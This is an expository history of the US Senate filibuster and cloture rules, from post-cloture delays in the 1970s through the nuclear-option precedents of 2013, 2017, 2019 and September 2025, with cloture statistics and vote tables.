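Allen and others soon found that they could keep blocking a bill after losing a cloture vote, because roll calls, quorum calls and the reading of amendments did not count against a senator's hour of debate. In 1977 two Democrats, James Abourezk and Howard Metzenbaum, filed more than 500 amendments to a natural gas bill before the cloture vote. They then held up the bill for 13 days and a night, with 121 roll calls.

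Byrd, now majority leader, broke this filibuster with the help of Mondale, now vice president. Mondale ruled that the presiding officer could reject dilatory amendments without waiting for a senator to object, and the Senate backed him, 79 to 14. Byrd then called up 33 amendments. Mondale ruled each one out of order, and Byrd called up the next before anyone could appeal.

In January 1979 Byrd proposed a time limit on business after cloture and threatened to use the constitutional option if opponents filibustered the proposal. He had opposed the reformers' use of that option in 1975, but said recent bitter experience had changed his mind. The Senate reached an agreement to consider the proposal and in February voted 78 to 16 to cap all business after cloture at 100 hours. It cut the cap to 30 hours in 1986, in a resolution that also let television cameras into the chamber. A minority that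 lost a cloture vote now had only limited obstruction, meaning it could delay a decision but not stop it.

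## How blocking became cheap: the silent filibuster

The limits of 1979 and 1986 helped only majorities that had already won a cloture vote. A minority of 41 could still stop a bill before that point, and by 1979 it could do so with almost no effort. Senators block a bill in a talking filibuster by holding the floor with speeches, but in a silent filibuster they only have to withhold the votes for cloture. The Senate moved from talking to silent filibusters between about 1960 and the mid-1970s, mostly because senators changed how they used their time.

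### What a talking filibuster cost

A senator who holds the floor must stand and talk more or less continuously. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina set the record in August 1957, at 24 hours and 18 minutes. Allies can give the speaker only limited relief because a senator who simply yields to a colleague may lose the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service. But they can ask questions, and presiding officers are reluctant to hurry a senator who takes a long time to ask one.

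All-night sessions were at least as hard on the majority. The blockers needed only one senator in the chamber at any hour, but the majority needed 51 senators nearby for a quorum. Any senator who gets the floor can suggest that a quorum is missing, and the clerk then calls the roll. If too few senators answer, the Senate has to adjourn or send for the absentees. The blockers have no reason to answer, so the majority may have to supply the whole quorum, as Reed's Republicans did in 1890. During a filibuster in 1988, Robert Byrd had the sergeant-at-arms drag Bob Packwood, an Oregon Republican, to the floor, according to the political science site Good Authority.

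Both sides also gave up everything else the Senate might have done in the meantime. Eric Schickler, writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, compares these contests to wars of attrition. In his account, the minority won only if it cared much more about the bill than the majority did, or persuaded some of the majority that the public opposed the bill.

Committed majorities often won, even when they were narrow. Schickler reports that of 19 major tariff laws enacted between 1828 and 1932, 13 passed the Senate with less than two-thirds in favor and nine with less than 60 percent. These figures cover only bills that became law, and they don't show whether opponents tried to block them. Two tariff bills of 1921 and 1922 are better evidence because both passed despite filibusters, with less than two-thirds in favor and without cloture, as Wawro (2010) points out in *The Filibuster and Filibuster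 Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975*. But filibusters could defeat a majority. Wawro cites a count by Sarah Binder and Steven Smith of 16 bills that filibusters killed between 1917 and 1975 although the bills seemed to have the support of the president and of majorities in both chambers.

Majorities could wait out obstruction because they had little else to do. Magliocca's *Reforming the Filibuster* cites a journalist who observed in 1827 that the Senate usually met from noon until three, and not on every weekday. Majorities could not wait at the end of a Congress, when unfinished bills were about to die. About a third of the obstruction before 1917 took place in a Congress's last thirty days.

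### Why majorities stopped waiting

In *Well, How Did We Get Here?* (The Monkey Cage, 2009), the political scientist Gregory Koger argues that filibusters became routine because majorities stopped trying to outlast them and turned to cloture votes. Waiting had become too disruptive. The federal government had grown, so the Senate had more to do and each delay held up more work. Senators had also begun flying to more speeches and fundraisers. Many wanted to be in Washington only from Tuesday to Thursday, and some insisted that leaders keep major bills off the floor while they were away.

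In early 1960 Lyndon Johnson tried to outlast opponents of a civil rights bill, with cots set up for senators near the chamber. He failed, and so did a cloture vote. Mike Mansfield, who succeeded him as majority leader, concluded that attrition wasted time and made the Senate look bad, and preferred cloture. In August 1962 the Senate invoked cloture for the first time since 1927, on a communications satellite bill. It did so again in 1964 on a civil rights bill, and after that senators more readily treated cloture as an ordinary tool.

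Koger tested his account against filibusters from 1901 to 2004. Turnover among senators, partisanship and threats of reform were not strongly related to how often senators filibustered. The rule changes of 1917, 1949 and 1959 had no clear effect either, and filibusters became more common after the change of 1975. The Twentieth Amendment moved the congressional calendar, which did reduce filibustering in the final months of each Congress. That result fits his theory well, since time had been scarcest in those months.

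### Two tracks, holds and absent opponents

In the early 1970s Mansfield and Byrd, then his deputy, introduced two-track scheduling. While one bill was stuck, the Senate could spend part of the day on other business by unanimous consent. This helped the majority, because a filibuster of one bill no longer held up all the others, but it also freed opponents from having to hold the floor. According to Magliocca, the second track eventually became a formality. When senators made a credible threat to filibuster, the leader put the bill aside until he had the votes for cloture, often without any floor debate on it.

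Many observers blame two-track scheduling for the rise of the filibuster, but Wawro, drawing on his work with Schickler, considers it more a symptom than a cause. He argues that senators' schedules were already so crowded that leaders could not wait out a filibuster and would have set blocked bills aside even without a two-track system. The timing gives him some support, because the number of filibusters began to climb sharply in the 1960s, before the system existed. The two explanations are compatible, however. Crowded schedules explain why leaders wanted a second track, and the second track removed most of the remaining burden of conducting a filibuster.

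Holds made blocking even easier, since a message to the party leader could be enough. Smith (2010), in *The Senate Syndrome*, dates their regular use to the 1970s and notes that senators sometimes held up a bill only to win a concession on something unrelated. Howard Baker and Bob Dole later tried to resist holds as party leaders, but neither stopped the practice. Baker announced in 1982 that he would not treat holds as automatically binding, and Dole threatened weekend and around-the-clock sessions and made opponents obstruct in person, as Legislative Procedure's *Why Senators Surrendered Power to Party Leaders* recounts.

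The 1975 cloture rule also freed opponents from having to turn up for the vote. Cloture had previously required two-thirds of those voting, so opponents needed more than one senator in the chamber for every two on the other side. If 55 senators voted for cloture and only 20 voted against it, cloture succeeded. Under the fixed threshold of 60, the same vote fails, and it would fail even if none of the 20 had come.

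### What the cloture counts show

The Senate publishes its own counts of cloture motions. Its *Senate Action on Cloture Motions* covers 1917 to 2012, and *get_senate_cloture_votes()*, the manual page of a program that reads the Senate's website, gives the figures up to 2024. The Senate's *Cloture Motions* (2026) lists every motion from January 2025 to May 20, 2026. A Congress lasts two years, so this list covers only part of one.

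| Years | Congresses | Motions filed | Average per Congress | Times the Senate invoked cloture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917–1960 | 22 | 30 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1961–1970 | 5 | 28 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 1971–1980 | 5 | 160 | 32 | 44 |
| 1981–1990 | 5 | 205 | 41 | 54 |
| 1991–2000 | 5 | 362 | 72 | 92 |
| 2001–2010 | 5 | 477 | 95 | 204 |
| 2011–2020 | 5 | 1,024 | 205 | 715 |
| 2021–2024 | 2 | 602 | 301 | 497 |
| January 2025 to May 20, 2026 | Part of one | 253 | n/a | n/a |

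Cloture motions first jumped sharply in the early 1970s. Senators filed 7 in 1969–1970, 24 in the next Congress and 44 in the one after that, so the increase was well under way before the threshold changed in 1975. The second big jump, from 68 to 139, came when Democrats took control after the 2006 elections. According to Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn’t Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation* (July 2026), nearly two-thirds of all the motions since 1917 date from the last 18 years.

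Cloture counts do not measure the number of filibusters, because leaders now file for cloture to manage the schedule, often before anyone has obstructed anything, and sometimes to keep unrelated amendments off a bill. In May 2026 the Senate voted 99 to 0 for cloture on taking up a resolution to withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns. One senator may have refused unanimous consent, but no minority was trying to defeat the resolution.

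Repeated attempts also inflate the totals. Ten of the motions filed between September 29 and November 10, 2025, just before and during that fall's shutdown, were on a single government funding bill. The totals also depend on how votes and motions covering several nominees are counted. Brookings' *Attempted and Successful Cloture Votes, 66th* (2017) counts one 1993 vote on five nominees as five attempts, while the Senate's list counts a May 2026 motion covering 49 nominees as one.

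Nominations distort the recent figures most, because cloture on most of them has required only a simple majority since 2013. Most of the motions filed since January 2025 concern nominees, and the high success rate of the last decade largely reflects these votes. Not all of the 497 successful cloture motions in 2021–2024 involved 60 senators defeating a filibuster.

The counts also leave out the filibusters that take the least effort. If a leader drops a bill because of a hold or a threat, nobody files a cloture motion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations* states that there is no way to identify a filibuster that senators only threatened. The totals may therefore overstate open obstruction and understate how often the minority gets its way.

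Two other measures support the cloture counts. Koger searched news stories for filibusters and found an average of 3.2 a year in 1951–1960 and 16.5 a year in 1981–2004. Smith counted objections to the majority party's requests for unanimous consent, which averaged more than one per day of session in 2007–2008. All three measures rise steeply, even though each has different flaws. Koger's count, for example, depends on what reporters choose to call a filibuster.

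### From cheap use to routine use

When a filibuster took days of speaking, senators saved it for the bills they hated most, so going through with one showed the majority how strongly they felt. Bloch Rubin (2024), in *Filibuster Reform*, notes that a filibuster that requires little effort is a much noisier signal, since little stops senators from using it on issues they care about only weakly. A majority leader facing a silent filibuster cannot easily tell whether the other side would fight for a month or give up within days.

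An informal restraint on filibustering disappeared at about the same time. According to Magliocca, southern senators had avoided filibustering other bills to protect the filibuster for use against civil rights. After they lost that fight in the mid-1960s, they had less reason to hold back. Smith likewise argues that the end of the civil rights battles freed southern Democrats to filibuster the rest of the liberal agenda.

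A talking filibuster needed a small team with great stamina, such as the eleven senators of 1917, while a silent one needs 41 senators who will withhold their votes, which usually means most of a party. Koger and Smith disagree about how much the growing distance between the parties contributed to the rise in filibusters. Smith thinks it encouraged party leaders to use every procedural tool they had. Koger objects that partisanship was also high in the early twentieth century, when filibusters were rare, and that "you can't explain a trend with a cycle". His own analysis even links polarization to less filibustering, though he is skeptical of that result.

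Koger's objection is convincing about the origins of the silent filibuster, because filibusters multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, when the parties were not far apart. It is weaker for the period since 1990. Partisanship was also high in 1910, but a party could not filibuster by staying away, because opponents of a bill still had to hold the floor. Once 41 senators could block a bill just by withholding their votes, a united minority party could block almost any bill, and polarization united the parties.

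### Why the majority's total cost rose

Two-track scheduling also reduced the burden of each filibuster on the majority, since other business could continue. But by Koger's count filibusters became about five times as frequent, so the burden of each would have had to fall by about four-fifths to keep the total the same. It probably fell by much less, because under attrition a majority of 55 could often pass its bill if it was willing to lose a few weeks, whereas with a silent filibuster it loses the bill.

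A majority with 60 votes still loses time. The Congressional Research Service worked through a typical case in which opponents use every delay the rules allow. Final passage comes on the eleventh day of session, 15 calendar days after the leader first moves to take up the bill. Ten such bills would take 110 days of session. The second track helps only partly, because after a successful cloture vote the Senate can turn to other business only by unanimous consent. Magliocca compares the result to the last days of an old Congress, except that the shortage of time now lasts the full two years.

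This shortage makes threats more powerful. A senator who lacks the votes to stop one bill can threaten to delay the three bills scheduled ahead of it, and the majority may make concessions on that bill to save the other three. Leaders also accept amendments they dislike, even when they have 60 votes, because they prefer a quick deal to spending two weeks on the floor. None of these concessions appear in the cloture counts.

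In 2007–2008 Republicans forced the Democrats, who had 51 seats, to find 60 votes on immigration, energy, climate change and the minimum wage. The Democrats lost about half of their cloture votes in that Congress. But Bloch Rubin reports that political scientists have found disagreement within the majority party to be the most common reason a majority fails to pass its program, and that filibuster threats do not account for a larger share of failures than they used to. That share could stay constant even if the majority spent more time and made more concessions on the bills that did pass.

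Majorities responded with restrictions, a pattern Smith calls the "obstruct-and-restrict" syndrome. Leaders filed for cloture earlier and filled the available amendment slots so that the minority could not offer any amendments. They combined spending bills into huge packages that senators had to accept or reject whole. The minority then cited these tactics as a reason to vote against cloture, which gave leaders another reason to restrict amendments.

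Majorities were slow to turn against the filibuster, even as it hindered them more. Soon after the Republicans won the Senate in the 1994 elections, two Democrats proposed letting the cloture threshold fall in steps from 60 to 51 over a series of votes. The new majority distrusted the sponsors and expected a long filibuster over the change. The Senate rejected the proposal, 76 to 19, and filibusters then killed or drastically altered several bills in the Republicans' program.

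## Judicial nominations: the truce of 2005 and the rule change of 2013

In 2005 and again in 2013, a Senate majority with 55 votes threatened to use the nuclear option to stop the minority from blocking judges. Republicans dropped the threat in 2005 after 14 senators negotiated a truce, but Democrats carried it out in 2013. The majorities were the same size and the threats nearly identical, so something else must have changed between 2005 and 2013.

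### Filibusters against Bush's nominees

A majority can block judges without a filibuster, because it controls the committees. Walter Oleszek reports in *The “Memorandum of Understanding”* (2005) that more than 60 of Bill Clinton's judicial nominees never got a hearing or waited years for the Republican Senate to act. Democrats blocked several of George W. Bush's nominees while they controlled the Senate in 2001 and 2002, and turned to the filibuster after they lost control.

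They concentrated on the federal appeals courts, which rank just below the Supreme Court. At the time, the Supreme Court decided about 80 cases a year and the appeals courts more than 63,000, so an appeals court usually had the last word. Presidents also choose many Supreme Court justices from these courts. In 2003 and 2004, Democrats defeated cloture on ten appeals court nominees, according to the Congressional Research Service. All ten had majority support in their last cloture vote. Republicans tried seven times to invoke cloture on one of them, Miguel Estrada, who never got a confirmation vote.

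### Frist's threat

Bill Frist, the Republican leader, first tried to change the text of the rule. He proposed that the cloture threshold for a nominee fall with each successive vote until a majority was enough. The Rules Committee approved the proposal, but it never reached the floor. Palmer (2005), in *Changing Senate Rules or Procedures*, notes that observers attributed this to the two-thirds vote needed to end a filibuster of a rule change.

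In 2005 Frist offered the Democrats up to 100 hours of debate on each nominee if a confirmation vote followed. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, rejected any limit on the right to filibuster judges. Talks broke down on May 16. Two days later Frist called up the nomination of Priscilla Owen, whom Democrats had blocked in the previous Congress, and the Senate scheduled a cloture vote for May 24.

Everyone expected that vote to fail. In the scenario Oleszek describes, a Republican would then have objected that further debate was a delaying tactic, and the presiding officer, perhaps Vice President Dick Cheney, would have agreed. Democrats would have appealed, and a majority would have tabled the appeal. Unlike the 2013 procedure, this plan needed a presiding officer willing to depart from precedent.

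### The Gang of Fourteen

On May 23, the day before the vote, seven Democrats and seven Republicans signed a memorandum that stopped Frist. All fourteen promised to vote for cloture on Owen, Janice Rogers Brown and William Pryor, but made no promise about William Myers and Henry Saad. They agreed to filibuster future judicial nominees only under "extraordinary circumstances", and each signer would decide whether such circumstances existed. They also promised to oppose any rule change or reinterpretation that would force votes on judges during that Congress, which ran until January 2007.

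Fourteen senators could stop both sides because neither side had many votes to spare. Frist needed 50 votes, with Cheney breaking the tie, and without the seven Republicans he had 48. The Democrats had 45 votes, including an independent's, and needed 41 to block a nominee. Without their seven signers they had 38. Six Republicans and five Democrats would have been enough, so the deal could survive the loss of one Republican and two Democrats.

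The Republicans' promise was conditional in practice. Three of them, John Warner, Lindsey Graham and Mike DeWine, said publicly that they would back Frist if Democratic signers joined filibusters for ordinary reasons, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Legislative Lowdown* (2005). Together with the 48 Republicans outside the group, they would have given him 51 votes.

The signers did not agree on what "extraordinary circumstances" meant. One told reporters the phrase covered extreme ideological positions, while another said ideological attacks did not qualify. The vagueness probably made the deal easier to sign. The next morning, the party leaders disagreed about whether the option was still available. Frist said in the Congressional Record (2005) that it "remains on the table". Reid, who would use it eight years later, called it "gone for our lifetime" in the Congressional Record's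 *Doing the Will of the People* (2005).

The Senate soon confirmed Owen, Brown and Pryor but never confirmed Myers or Saad. Owen won cloture by 81 votes to 18 but confirmation by only 55 to 43, so at least 26 senators voted to end debate without voting to confirm her.

Samuel Alito's nomination to the Supreme Court was a harder test. Palmer reports that talk of a filibuster and the nuclear option resumed within hours of Bush's announcement. In January 2006 the Senate invoked cloture by 72 votes to 25 and confirmed Alito by 58 to 42. His 42 opponents could have blocked him by all voting against cloture, but at least 17 did not.

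After the memorandum was signed, no judicial nominee was permanently blocked by a failed cloture vote until 2011. The truce was only part of the reason. Democrats controlled the Senate from 2007, so they no longer needed the filibuster to block Bush's nominees, and in Barack Obama's first two years as president Democrats had close to 60 seats or more.

### The bargains of January and July 2013

By 2013 the parties had switched roles, with Reid leading the majority and Republicans under Mitch McConnell blocking Obama's nominees. In January the Senate rejected a proposal by Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, to let fewer votes end debate after a longer delay. It adopted a milder change by 78 votes to 16, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to Senate Procedures at the Start of the 113th Congress*. The change cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to eight for most nominees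 and to two for district judges, who sit in the federal trial courts. The limits applied for two years, and cloture still required 60 votes.

Reid and McConnell also exchanged assurances, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Amending the Standing Rules and Procedure of the Senate* (2013). Reid expected timely votes on nominees "except in extraordinary circumstances", a phrase from the 2005 truce. McConnell promised only to process nominations in line with the Senate's norms and traditions. Reid in turn agreed that the Senate would consider other resolutions on its procedures that year or the next only if they went through the regular process, including the Rules Committee.

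By July Reid was threatening to end filibusters of executive nominees. Republicans had held up Richard Cordray, Obama's choice to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for two years because they wanted changes to the agency. Nearly all the senators met for more than three hours on July 15, and John McCain, one of the Gang of Fourteen, negotiated a settlement with Reid. Republicans let seven nominations go ahead. In return, Obama replaced two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board whose earlier recess appointments an appeals court had ruled invalid.

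The minority stopped blocking most of the nominees in dispute and gained only a delay in the rule change. Reid kept the right to change the rules, and McConnell said that controversial nominees would still need 60 votes, according to The Hill's *Nuclear option averted as GOP blinks*. The Center for American Progress Action Fund, a liberal advocacy group, says that McConnell had offered to let the same nominees through if Democrats promised never to threaten a rule change again, and that Reid refused. The Los Angeles Times' *In Obama win, Senate reaches filibuster deal* (2013) quotes McCain as saying of Reid that there was "no doubt in our mind he had the votes".

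### Three seats on the D.C. Circuit

The July bargain did not cover judges, and the next fight was over the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations. More than a quarter of its seats were vacant. Between October 31 and November 18, Republicans blocked three of Obama's nominees to the court: Patricia Millett, Cornelia Pillard and Robert Wilkins. Millett's cloture vote was 55 to 38.

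McConnell argued that the court did not have enough work to need more judges. He also claimed that Obama could not get his program through Congress and so was trying to fill the court with judges who would uphold regulations. In 2005 and in July, negotiators had compromised by trading some nominees for others. A similar deal was difficult now because Republicans objected to filling the seats at all, whoever the nominees were.

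### The case for the change and the case against it

Reid said that filibusters had stopped 168 executive and judicial nominations in the country's history, or at least tried to, and that half of these had come under Obama. The Congressional Research Service counted nominations on which somebody moved for cloture:

| Years | Nominations with a cloture motion | Cloture finally rejected |
|---|---|---|
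| 1949–1966 | 0 | 0 |
| 1967–1992 | 12 | 2 |
| 1993–1994 | 12 | 3 |
| 1995–2002 | 11 | 2 |
| 2003–2004 | 14 | 11 |
| 2005–2006 | 18 | 2 |
| 2007–2008 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–2010 | 21 | 2 |
| 2011–2012 | 33 | 5 |
| 2013, to November 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 28 |

The table leaves out four nominees whom Republicans blocked in 2013 but who won cloture after the rule change. With them, the last row would have 25 nominations and five rejections.

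Just over half of the 143 nominations date from Obama's presidency, which fits Reid's claim about timing. But a cloture motion does not prove that there was a filibuster. Reid also said that 20 of the 23 filibusters of district court nominees in history had come under Obama. Those figures match the Congressional Research Service's list of district court nominees with cloture motions, so Reid was evidently counting motions. The Senate confirmed all 20 Obama nominees, and in 19 cases supporters withdrew the motion before a vote. Republicans may still have caused long delays by refusing to schedule votes until Democrats filed for cloture. In 2010, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 0 for cloture on Barbara Keenan, an appeals court nominee, and then confirmed her by the same margin.

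McConnell replied that before the D.C. Circuit dispute the Senate had confirmed 215 of Obama's judges and rejected two. That figure doesn't account for delays. His claim that Democrats had started the practice of filibustering appeals court nominees was better supported. From 1980 to 2002 senators moved for cloture on a dozen such nominees and the Senate confirmed them all, but Democrats then blocked ten in two years.

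Both parties had reversed their positions since 2005, as the parties in the House had between 1880 and 1890. Frist had said that every judicial nominee deserved an "up-or-down vote", and Reid now used the same words. Reid argued that the change was fair because it would also help Republicans when they were in power.

McConnell accused Reid of breaking his word, quoting Reid's July statement that "We're not touching judges". He told the Democrats that they would regret the change, perhaps "a lot sooner than you think". He also called it wishful thinking to suppose that they could exempt the Supreme Court, since a Republican majority could use the same method to confirm its own justices, as one did in 2017.

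### The votes of November 21

Reid used the nuclear option on Millett's nomination. The Congressional Record (2013) lists six roll calls:

| Question | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take up the motion to reconsider Millett's failed cloture vote | 57 | 40 | Agreed |
| Adjourn until 5 p.m., as McConnell proposed | 46 | 54 | Rejected |
| Reconsider the cloture vote | 57 | 43 | Agreed |
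| Uphold the ruling against Reid's point of order | 48 | 52 | Ruling overturned |
| Uphold the new ruling that a majority is enough | 52 | 48 | Ruling upheld |
| End debate on Millett's nomination | 55 | 43 | Cloture invoked |

After the third vote, Reid raised a point of order that cloture on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court takes a simple majority. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who was presiding, ruled against him, as the rules required, and Reid appealed. Answering McConnell's questions, Leahy confirmed that a simple majority could overturn his ruling.

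In the fourth vote, senators overruled Leahy 52 to 48, which changed the threshold. McConnell then raised the opposite point of order, that nominations still needed three-fifths. Leahy ruled against him, citing the precedent the Senate had just set, and the same 52 senators upheld the ruling. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, complained afterward that senators had not had a chance to debate the change.

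Three Democrats, Carl Levin, Joe Manchin and Mark Pryor, voted to uphold Leahy's first ruling. All three then voted for cloture on Millett, so they apparently opposed the rule change rather than the nominee. Two Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, voted to give Millett a second cloture vote but opposed cloture once a majority was enough to invoke it.

Frist had lost seven of his 55 votes to the truce, while Reid lost only three in 2013. Turnover may be one reason, since only five of the Gang of Fourteen were still in the Senate, and only two of them, Pryor and Mary Landrieu, were Democrats. Landrieu voted with Reid. McConnell said some Democrats had never served a day in the minority, which may have made them less worried about losing the filibuster.

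The earlier bargains had also lost credibility. Reid complained that Republicans had gone on obstructing as if the July agreement had never existed. McConnell said that threats to change the rules now came every quarter and that Republicans would no longer negotiate with "a gun put to our head". If the minority had to give way whenever the majority made a threat, it had less to lose by refusing and risking the rule change. The votes alone can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

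### What the new precedent changed

The precedent lowered the threshold for cloture on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court, from three-fifths of all senators to a majority of those voting. Opponents therefore now had to vote to help defeat cloture, whereas before their absence had been enough. The 60-vote threshold for bills did not change.

The minority could no longer block nominees below the Supreme Court, but it could still delay them. A cloture motion had to wait two days, and the Senate had to finish with one contested nominee before voting on cloture for the next. Debate after cloture could last two, eight or 30 hours, depending on the post. Reid said that 75 executive nominees were waiting, and at eight hours each they could have taken 600 hours of floor time. The shorter limits expired with that Congress, and all nominations were again subject to the 30-hour limit.

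The Congressional Research Service also expected effects before nominees reached the floor. Opponents would have more reason to fight a nominee in committee, because the full Senate normally needed unanimous consent to take up a nominee the committee had not approved. Presidents would have less reason to choose people acceptable to 60 senators.

After the change, the Senate invoked cloture on the four nominees omitted from the table and confirmed them all. The Congressional Research Service ended its count of cloture motions at November 20, 2013. A majority that could win cloture alone had good reason to file more often, so later figures would not be comparable.

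## The Supreme Court rule change of 2017 and the nomination changes that followed

After November 2013, the minority could still block only Supreme Court nominees. Republicans won the Senate a year later and ended that power in April 2017. A minority could then only delay nominations, and Republican majorities reduced the delay in 2019 and 2025.

### The refusal to consider Merrick Garland

Justice Antonin Scalia died on February 13, 2016, with almost a year left in Barack Obama's presidency. Within hours Mitch McConnell, by then the majority leader, said the next president should fill the seat. Obama nominated Merrick Garland, the chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, in March. Republicans on the Judiciary Committee had already promised not to hold a hearing, and the nomination lapsed in January 2017 without one.

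Senate Republicans blocked Merrick Garland's nomination in 2016 without a filibuster. They held 54 seats and could have voted him down, but they also controlled the committees and the schedule, so they could block him by not holding a hearing or a vote. This would have worked even if cloture on Supreme Court nominees had already required only a simple majority.

McConnell cited a 1992 speech in which Joe Biden, then chairman of the Judiciary Committee, said the Senate should put off any Supreme Court nomination until after that year's election. No seat fell vacant in 1992, so we don't know whether Democrats would have followed Biden's advice. In October 2020 McConnell's majority confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before a presidential election. He said the cases differed because different parties had controlled the Senate and the presidency in 2016 but not in 2020.

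### The filibuster of Neil Gorsuch

Donald Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch, an appeals court judge, to Scalia's seat in January 2017. Republicans had 52 votes in the Senate and Democrats had 48, more than enough for a filibuster. Many Democrats thought that Republicans had stolen the seat.

*Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations* (Heitshusen, 2017) describes the votes that changed the rule. McConnell filed for cloture on Neil Gorsuch's nomination on April 4, and the vote failed on April 6, 55 to 45. He then followed the same steps as Harry Reid had in 2013, but claimed in his point of order that Reid's precedent already covered every nomination. Reid had explicitly exempted the Supreme Court, and the presiding officer ruled against McConnell. The Senate overturned that ruling, 52 to 48. Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader, had tried to postpone the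 cloture vote until after a recess and then to adjourn until 5 p.m., but lost both votes by the same margin. The Senate invoked cloture that day and confirmed Gorsuch on April 7, 54 to 45.

All 52 Republican senators supported the 2017 change, including John McCain, Lindsey Graham and Susan Collins, the last signers of the 2005 filibuster agreement still in the Senate. In 2013, three Democrats had opposed their own leader's rule change.

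The Democrats might have done better not to filibuster Gorsuch. He was replacing another conservative, and they could have saved the filibuster for a nominee who would change the balance of the Court. This would have helped only if Republicans had been less willing to change the rule later, and their unity in April 2017 suggests they would not have been. But a vote to change the rule might have been closer in October 2018, when the Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh by 50 votes to 48 after a bitter fight over an allegation of sexual assault. Republicans then had 51 seats, so two defections would have preserved the 60-vote threshold.

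### Hardball and forbearance

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet introduced the term "constitutional hardball" in 2004 for tactics that are legal but break the customs that let rival parties work together. One of his examples was the Democrats' filibusters of George W. Bush's judicial nominees. He argued that politicians play hardball when they think the stakes are very high, and few decisions in American politics have higher stakes than filling a lifetime seat on the nine-member Supreme Court.

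In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt stress the opposite habit, forbearance, which is restraint in using a legal power. They consider the treatment of Garland a grave breach of it.

A rough measure of a Senate minority's forbearance is the number of senators who oppose a nominee but still vote to end debate. At least 17 of Samuel Alito's 42 opponents did so in 2006, but only one of the 45 senators who voted against Gorsuch did, the Colorado Democrat Michael Bennet. Forbearance had therefore almost disappeared before the majority changed the rule. The Garland blockade may have destroyed it, but the filibusters of 2013 suggest that it was already weak.

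Scholars disagree about whether one party is more to blame. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen argue that both parties play hardball but that Republicans have done so more often and more aggressively since the mid-1990s. One reason they give is that a party that wants smaller government loses less when government stalls. David Bernstein replied that year that they had overlooked much of the Democrats' hardball, especially Obama's use of executive power when Congress would not act.

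The fights over nominations give both sides some support. Democrats were the first to filibuster appeals court nominees on a large scale and the first to use the nuclear option. Republicans have since used it in three different years. Democrats did not use it again for nominations when they controlled the Senate under Biden from 2021 to 2024, though they had at most 51 seats and benefited from the changes already made.

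The Garland blockade is the best evidence for Fishkin and Pozen's argument because Democrats have done nothing equivalent, though that could change soon. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, and two days later Schumer promised to keep any "right-winger" off the Supreme Court. He would not say whether he would hold a seat open until after the next presidential election, as McConnell had (Jalonick 2026, *Senate Democrats will not let Trump put a 'right-winger'*).

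### Delay becomes the target

After 2017 a united majority could confirm any nominee, but each contested one still took floor time. In early 2019 Republicans proposed a resolution to shorten the 30 hours of debate allowed after cloture, and Democrats filibustered it. On April 3 the majority used the nuclear option to cut the limit to two hours for district judges and most executive nominees. The vote was 51 to 48, with Collins and Mike Lee of Utah joining the Democrats. The 30-hour limit still applies to nominees for the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and 21 top executive posts.

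Leaders could now file cloture motions on several nominees at once and confirm them on the same day. But confirming three nominees took six roll calls, about two hours apart, according to the Congressional Research Service. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* (2025) estimates that a contested nominee took about three and a half hours, given an average roll call of 40 minutes. At that rate, filling all of the roughly 1,340 posts that require confirmation would take nearly 4,700 hours, more than twice as long as the Senate sat in 2021 and 2022 combined.

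The Senate had avoided this problem by approving most nominees by unanimous consent. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, described the decline of this practice in the Congressional Record (2025). Ninety-eight percent of civilian nominees got through without a roll call under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, and 90 percent did under George W. Bush and Obama. The share fell to 65 percent in Trump's first term, 57 percent under Biden, and zero in the first eight months of Trump's second term.

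Both parties contributed to the decline, since Democrats were in the minority for most of the nominations in Trump's first term and Republicans for those under Biden. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, reminded Cornyn that one Republican had held up routine military promotions for nearly a year under Biden. But the Democrats in 2025 were the first minority to refuse consent for every civilian nominee. That May, Schumer announced blanket holds on Justice Department nominees, according to the Senate Majority Leader's office (2025).

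Padilla defended the refusals by saying that many nominees were unfit and that the administration was unlawfully withholding money and abolishing agencies Congress had created. He also said the two parties were close to agreeing on a list of less objectionable nominees before the August recess, until Trump told Schumer to "go to hell". A minority that can no longer block nominees can still offer faster confirmations in exchange for concessions, but only if the president prefers bargaining to waiting.

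Nominations did take up much of the majority's time. By December 18, the Senate had held 655 roll calls in 2025, more than in all but one year since 1947, and about 54 percent of them concerned nominations, according to the Senate Majority Leader's office. Cornyn complained that senators were voting on jobs he had never heard of when they could have been working on larger problems. In September, more than 140 nominees were waiting for confirmation.

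### The precedents of September 2025

Republicans wanted to confirm nominees in groups. Democrats had suggested this in 2023, when they controlled the Senate and the White House. Amy Klobuchar's plan would have allowed groups of up to ten, according to Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees*.

On September 9, 2025, Cornyn asked for unanimous consent to adopt a very similar plan. Padilla said that Democrats might well agree if it took effect on January 20, 2029. Nobody could know which party would benefit then, so senators would have to judge the rule on its merits. Cornyn replied that Trump could not be expected to govern for three more years without his team, and neither side gave way.

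Padilla's condition was a reasonable test of a rule's fairness, and he said Democrats had met it in 2024 by proposing changes that would start after that year's election. Republicans had shown little interest. But a rule that starts in three years does not reduce a current backlog, and that backlog was why Republicans wanted the change.

The majority then set three precedents in nine days. It tabled Schumer's objection on September 9, 53 to 46, and overruled the presiding officer on September 11, 53 to 45. Those two votes ensured that John Thune's resolution naming 48 nominees would not need 60 votes. On September 17 the majority overruled the presiding officer again, 52 to 47, and lowered the cloture threshold for the nominees themselves.

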